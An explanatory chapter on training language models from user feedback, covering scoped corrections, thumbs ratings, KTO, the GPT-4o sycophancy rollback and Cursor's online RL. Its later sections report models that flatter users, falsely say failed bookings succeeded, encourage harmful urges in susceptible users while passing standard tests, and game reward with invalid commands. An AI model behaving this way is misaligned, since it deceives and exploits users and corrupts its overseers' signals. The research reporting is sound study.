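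Examples can clarify where a vague comment applies. Suppose someone comments that certain Python questions should be answered with code alone. The comment applies to a request to write a queue in Python, but not to a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular, which looks similar but needs a normal answer.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 comments on a model with 7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They wrote half the comments, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table, the "follows" column measures how much better the new answers follow the comment where it applies. The "spills over" column measures how much the answers change where the comment doesn't apply, so lower is better. The overall score gives the two equal weight.

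| Method | Follows | Spills over | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the comment in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but first reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Train on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Train to prefer revised answers, with no other prompts | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
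| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Putting the comment in the prompt made the model follow it best, but also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, even though the prompt told the model to apply the comment only where relevant. C3PO prevented most of these unwanted changes, but the model followed the comment somewhat less well. However, GPT-4 wrote both the prompts where the comment should apply and the prompts where it shouldn't, and also scored most of the answers. The results therefore show that the model learned when the comment applies according to GPT-4's judgment, which may differ from the judgment of the person who made the comment.

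### Working out how far a comment reaches

The way people phrase advice can affect how much it helps a learner. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions, such as "pick the spotted red mushroom", from descriptions, such as "blue mushrooms are worth −2". The learner can follow the instruction only if that mushroom is there, but it can use the description wherever there are blue mushrooms. In simulations, instructions worked better when the learner had one choice to make, and descriptions worked better when it would have to make many choices on its own.

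People followed the same pattern. In an experiment, 99 participants advised tourists visiting mushroom patches. They preferred to give instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to those who would visit several. An agent that hears an instruction can therefore infer that the speaker was probably thinking only of the present case, so it should generalise cautiously. An agent that made this inference earned an average of 0.94 per choice in future patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the same advice literally.

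Some comments give no such clue. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." The rule could be to keep drinks away from laptops or away from edges. If someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the first rule still forbids putting the glass beside it, but the second allows it.

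CRAFT combines memories of past verdicts with rules. If the robot has received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it relies on that memory. Otherwise, it combines predictions from its memories, from about 1,800 possible rules, and from a simple statistical model, giving more weight to whichever has predicted earlier verdicts best. In simulated tests with yes-or-no verdicts, an acceptable action scored 1, an unacceptable one scored −1, and doing nothing scored 0. In new situations, CRAFT averaged 0.56, compared with 0.49 for memory alone and 0.86 for a program given the true rule.

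Asking a language model to write the rules didn't reliably solve the problem. A model with 8 billion parameters did much worse than a version of CRAFT, mostly because its rules were too narrow. A much stronger model, given stored examples and rules it could edit, was competitive with CRAFT in a simulated robot test. It completed 94 of 120 jobs acceptably and chose 9 wrong actions, while CRAFT completed 96 and chose 13. The test covered only six sequences of jobs, which is too few to tell which is better.

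Another approach is to store the conditions explicitly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) has customer-service agents write rules in the form "when this situation arises, if the customer does this, then take this action". A future agent must be able to observe each condition in the conversation. If two confirmed rules give different actions for the same situation, the agent can merge them by adding the customer behaviour that distinguishes the two cases.

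Even a rule with the right conditions helps only if the agent follows it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that one user had given to coding agents, such as reminders to clean up temporary files. They gave six models 19 new tasks in which 29 of these preferences applied. Without any reminder, the models followed 31.6% of the preferences. They followed 55.0% when the prompt included all the user's rules and 54.0% when it included only the relevant ones. Adding explicit conditions and checking the agent's work against them raised the figure to 70.1%.

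TellOnce automates this process. It extracts the scope, conditions and exceptions from each correction, updates older rules that conflict with it, and writes a check where it can. In one benchmark with simulated users, a strong model broke at least one preference in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce and in 81.5% with the best competing memory system. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the relevant rules as text but left out the checks, the strong model did so in 55.5% of rounds. Even with the full system, a smaller model broke at least one preference in 68.8% of rounds.

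## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of language models

Most chatbot users never explain what they disliked about an answer, but some press thumbs-up or thumbs-down below it. This is also binary feedback, but it comes from a great many people and applies to a whole answer, which may be hundreds of words long. It is also extremely sparse. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about one message in a thousand.

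### One label for a whole answer

A thumbs-down applies to a whole answer, even one that contains a correct fact, a wrong date and a friendly offer of help. It is impossible to tell from that rating alone which parts the rater disliked, but it might be possible to infer this from many ratings of answers that combine such parts differently.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, proved that this can work under certain assumptions. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps, called an episode, and only then receives a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. A known list of features, φ(τ), describes the whole episode τ. The features might record which action the agent took in which state at each step. The probability of a 1 is

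$$P(1\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

where the weights w are fixed but unknown. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it compares the episode's score with zero instead of with another episode's score.

After each episode, the algorithm re-estimates the weights and where each action leads. It then chooses the policy that would do best if everything still uncertain turned out favourably, which makes it try behaviour it knows little about. Chatterji and colleagues measure its regret, the expected number of successes it loses compared with using the best policy from the start. Over N episodes, the regret very probably grows no faster than √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many episodes, the upper bound on the average loss per episode therefore falls to about a tenth.

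Regret also grows with √N for agents that receive a reward at every step, so getting only one label per episode doesn't change the rate, although it makes the constant larger. The bigger problem is that choosing the optimistic policy may take too much computation. Chatterji and colleagues give a faster version for features that add up step by step and that the agent can explore fully. Its regret grows with N^(2/3), so running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average loss only to about 22% of its earlier value.

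Judging whole episodes also makes the best action depend on everything the agent did earlier, even if its current state is the same. Suppose the score is −2 before the last step. The agent can finish safely, which adds nothing, or gamble on gaining or losing 2 with equal probability. The gamble is better, succeeding 26% of the time compared with 12% for the safe finish. If the score is +2 instead, the safe finish is better, succeeding 88% of the time compared with 74% for the gamble.

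For language models, the theorem is encouraging but has little practical use. The guarantee gets worse as the number of states grows, and for a language model every possible sequence of preceding text is a separate state. The theorem also requires a label after every episode and a single set of weights, which treats the labels as if one person with fixed standards had given them all.

### A lenient user and a strict user

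Real users differ in how good an answer must be to earn a thumbs-up. Suppose two users would score every answer the same out of 10, but one gives a thumbs-up for 4 or more and the other only for 8 or more. The first would give an answer worth 6 a thumbs-up, and the second would give it a thumbs-down. If they were asked to choose between an answer worth 6 and one worth 7, both would choose the 7.

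Opposite ratings might average out if both users received the same mixture of answers. Suppose instead that the lenient user writes chattily and usually gets chatty replies, while the strict user writes tersely and usually gets terse ones. All 200 answers in this table are worth 6.

| | Chatty answers | Terse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient user | 80, all thumbs-up | 20, all thumbs-up |
| Strict user | 20, all thumbs-down | 80, all thumbs-down |
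| Share with thumbs-up | 80% | 20% |

A model that predicts ratings from answer style alone would score chatty answers much higher than terse ones. Asking either user to compare a chatty answer with a terse one would avoid this error, because they would call it a tie. Knowing who gave each rating would also avoid it, because neither user rates chatty answers higher.

Comparisons don't correct for tastes that users share, however. If both users enjoy flattery, their comparisons will agree that the flattering answer is better.

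### KTO: learning without pairs

Reward models fitted to comparisons need two answers to the same prompt, but a chatbot user normally sees only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for learning from single answers labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

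For a prompt x and an answer y, KTO first calculates

$$r=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π_ref is the model before this training and π_θ is the model now. If training has doubled the answer's probability, r is 0.69. KTO then gives the answer a value, v:

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

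Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. The remaining terms are:

- σ is the S-shaped curve again, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- z₀ is the reference point, the average r of the answers the model would currently give.
- β sets how quickly v levels off as r moves away from z₀. The usual setting is 0.1.
- λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad labels count, which helps when one kind is much rarer.

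For example, when β and both λs are 1 and z₀ is 0.5, an answer with an r of 2 has a value of 0.82 if it is labeled good and 0.18 if it is labeled bad. Training therefore raises the probability of answers labeled good and lowers the probability of those labeled bad.

In a pair, each answer provides a standard for judging the other. A single answer has no such standard, so the model could seem to improve by making a whole style more probable, even if good and bad answers share it. The reference point guards against this. If r rises to 2 but z₀ also rises to 2, the value of a good answer is 0.5, exactly where it started. (The difference r − z₀ has the same form as an advantage.)

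Calculating z₀ exactly would require generating many new answers. KTO instead matches each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same batch, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with 0. It treats z₀ as a constant when it updates the model, so z₀ only affects how much each example changes the model. Leaving it out still lowered scores by 4.0 points on a test of school mathematics and 3.6 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But z₀ measures how much training has changed the model, not how strict the user is, so it doesn't solve the problem with the lenient and strict users.

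KTO also learns little from labels that strongly contradict the model, because σ is almost flat far from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects the model from mistaken labels but can stop it from learning from difficult examples. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula instead give the most weight to labels that strongly contradict them.

The main alternative to KTO, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. To compare the two methods, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into a good and a bad example for KTO. They also tested KTO with only one answer from each pair. The table shows percentage scores for a model with 7 billion parameters.

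| Training | School mathematics | Difficult reasoning | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO, both answers | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one answer | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

KTO was clearly better at mathematics and reasoning, but about the same at the other two. In a further test, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and increased λ_D to compensate. Unpaired labels can therefore be at least as useful as pairs.

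However, these labels came from existing comparison datasets, so every "good" answer had beaten another answer to the same prompt. A thumbs-up from a lenient user is weaker evidence of quality. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary or noisy feedback, expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise, and say tests with deployed models are still needed.

### What users put hearts on

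Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so a correct answer that the user read and used but didn't heart had the same label as a bad one.

The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

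Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They tested each version with users on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

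The 28% increase raised the rate from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The trained chatbots were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who hadn't finished. Like the robots that learned to spin, it had learned to copy something that merely accompanied approval. This resembles a positive reward cycle but differs from one because the training scored each answer separately, so it didn't train the chatbot to collect more hearts later.

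New users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week later. But a heart mostly showed that the user liked the tone, which is a small part of what makes an answer good.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

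In the training described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and each has its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or say how it converted ratings into reward.

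OpenAI was less certain about the cause. In what it called an early assessment, it said that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in combination. It believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. In a shorter account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more directly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the rating signal, so how much it contributed is unknown.

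Changes that are harmless alone could together favor a flattering answer over an honest one. In an invented example, suppose the main signal gives the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.7, while each new signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With one new signal weighted at 15% and the main signal at 85%, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.925 to 0.73. With three new signals at 15% each, the main signal's weight falls to 55%, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.79 to 0.775.

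OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly gave good results, but none specifically tested for sycophancy. Small trials with users also looked positive, but they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up was likely to do well. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trials had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

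Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it was revising its use of ratings to favour long-term satisfaction.

### Learning whom to flatter

An average across users can also hide harm to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on its latest conversations. Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Because language models were bad at imitating people who rate only occasionally, the researchers treated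 the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described urges such as drinking or stealing, and the model learned to encourage those urges.

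Williams and colleagues then changed the second setting so that only some users were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded such encouragement. Each user had a short profile, and susceptible users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible.

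Suppose encouraging a susceptible user raises the rating by 5 points, while encouraging anyone else lowers it by 5. Encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 4.8 points, but encouraging only the 2% who are susceptible raises it by 0.1. The choice of training examples can magnify this small gain. The algorithm, as the researchers describe it, picks the top 6.25% of all conversations, so if susceptible users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples. In effect, the model had generalised correctly from its feedback, including to new users with similar profiles.

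The remedies Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the problem. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reliably detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original model, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

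These results are limited because they come from simulations. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful advice, and the booking tool failed every time. In one setting, users who were unsure whether to do something harmful always had a good experience if they did it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The results show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harm, but not how many real users would do so or how well a chatbot could recognise them.

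*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for cases that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could therefore reward this behaviour, although the finding doesn't show that such training caused it.

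### Accepted code and follow-up messages

What users do next can be more informative than a rating, especially if they have to live with the result. The company Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how they train it on whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

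$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. This avoids two problems with thumbs ratings. Almost every suggestion gets a response, and each is short enough that the response clearly applies to it.

The update formula requires suggestions from the current model, so the company releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. Deep COACH instead reused old feedback, so it could reinforce behaviour that no longer deserved praise. The company's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions, since the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% if both figures are relative changes (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

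*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. The team turns users' reactions into reward and can release an improved version about every five hours. In trials with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

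The agent also learned to avoid being judged. The company had discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so an invalid command never earned a negative reward. The agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The Frogger agent similarly stood still because it wasn't penalized for doing nothing. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

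They argue that real users are harder to fool than an automatic test because users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when it is wrong, but less convincing for personal advice, where a user may be pleased with a bad answer and never find out it was bad.

A follow-up message can also show which part of an answer was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence, and complains. Its method compares the probability the model gave each word of its answer with the probability it would give that word given the complaint. If the probability of an unwanted word falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the word's signal is ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, while a word that becomes more likely gets a positive signal. One complaint therefore yields a separate signal for every word,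 provided the model interprets the complaint correctly.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines such messages with a user's earlier conversations so the model can adapt to that person. It reports clear improvements over strong alternatives in results for individual users. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so they didn't test what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions to its own latest answers.

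Many follow-up messages express no opinion of the answer. *WildReward* (2026), which grades follow-up messages for satisfaction to train reward models, treats "Okay, next question" as unclear. In such cases, its instructions let the grader judge the answer directly and record a positive grade if it is excellent or a negative one if it is poor. This supplies some of the missing labels, but they reflect the grader's opinion rather than the user's.
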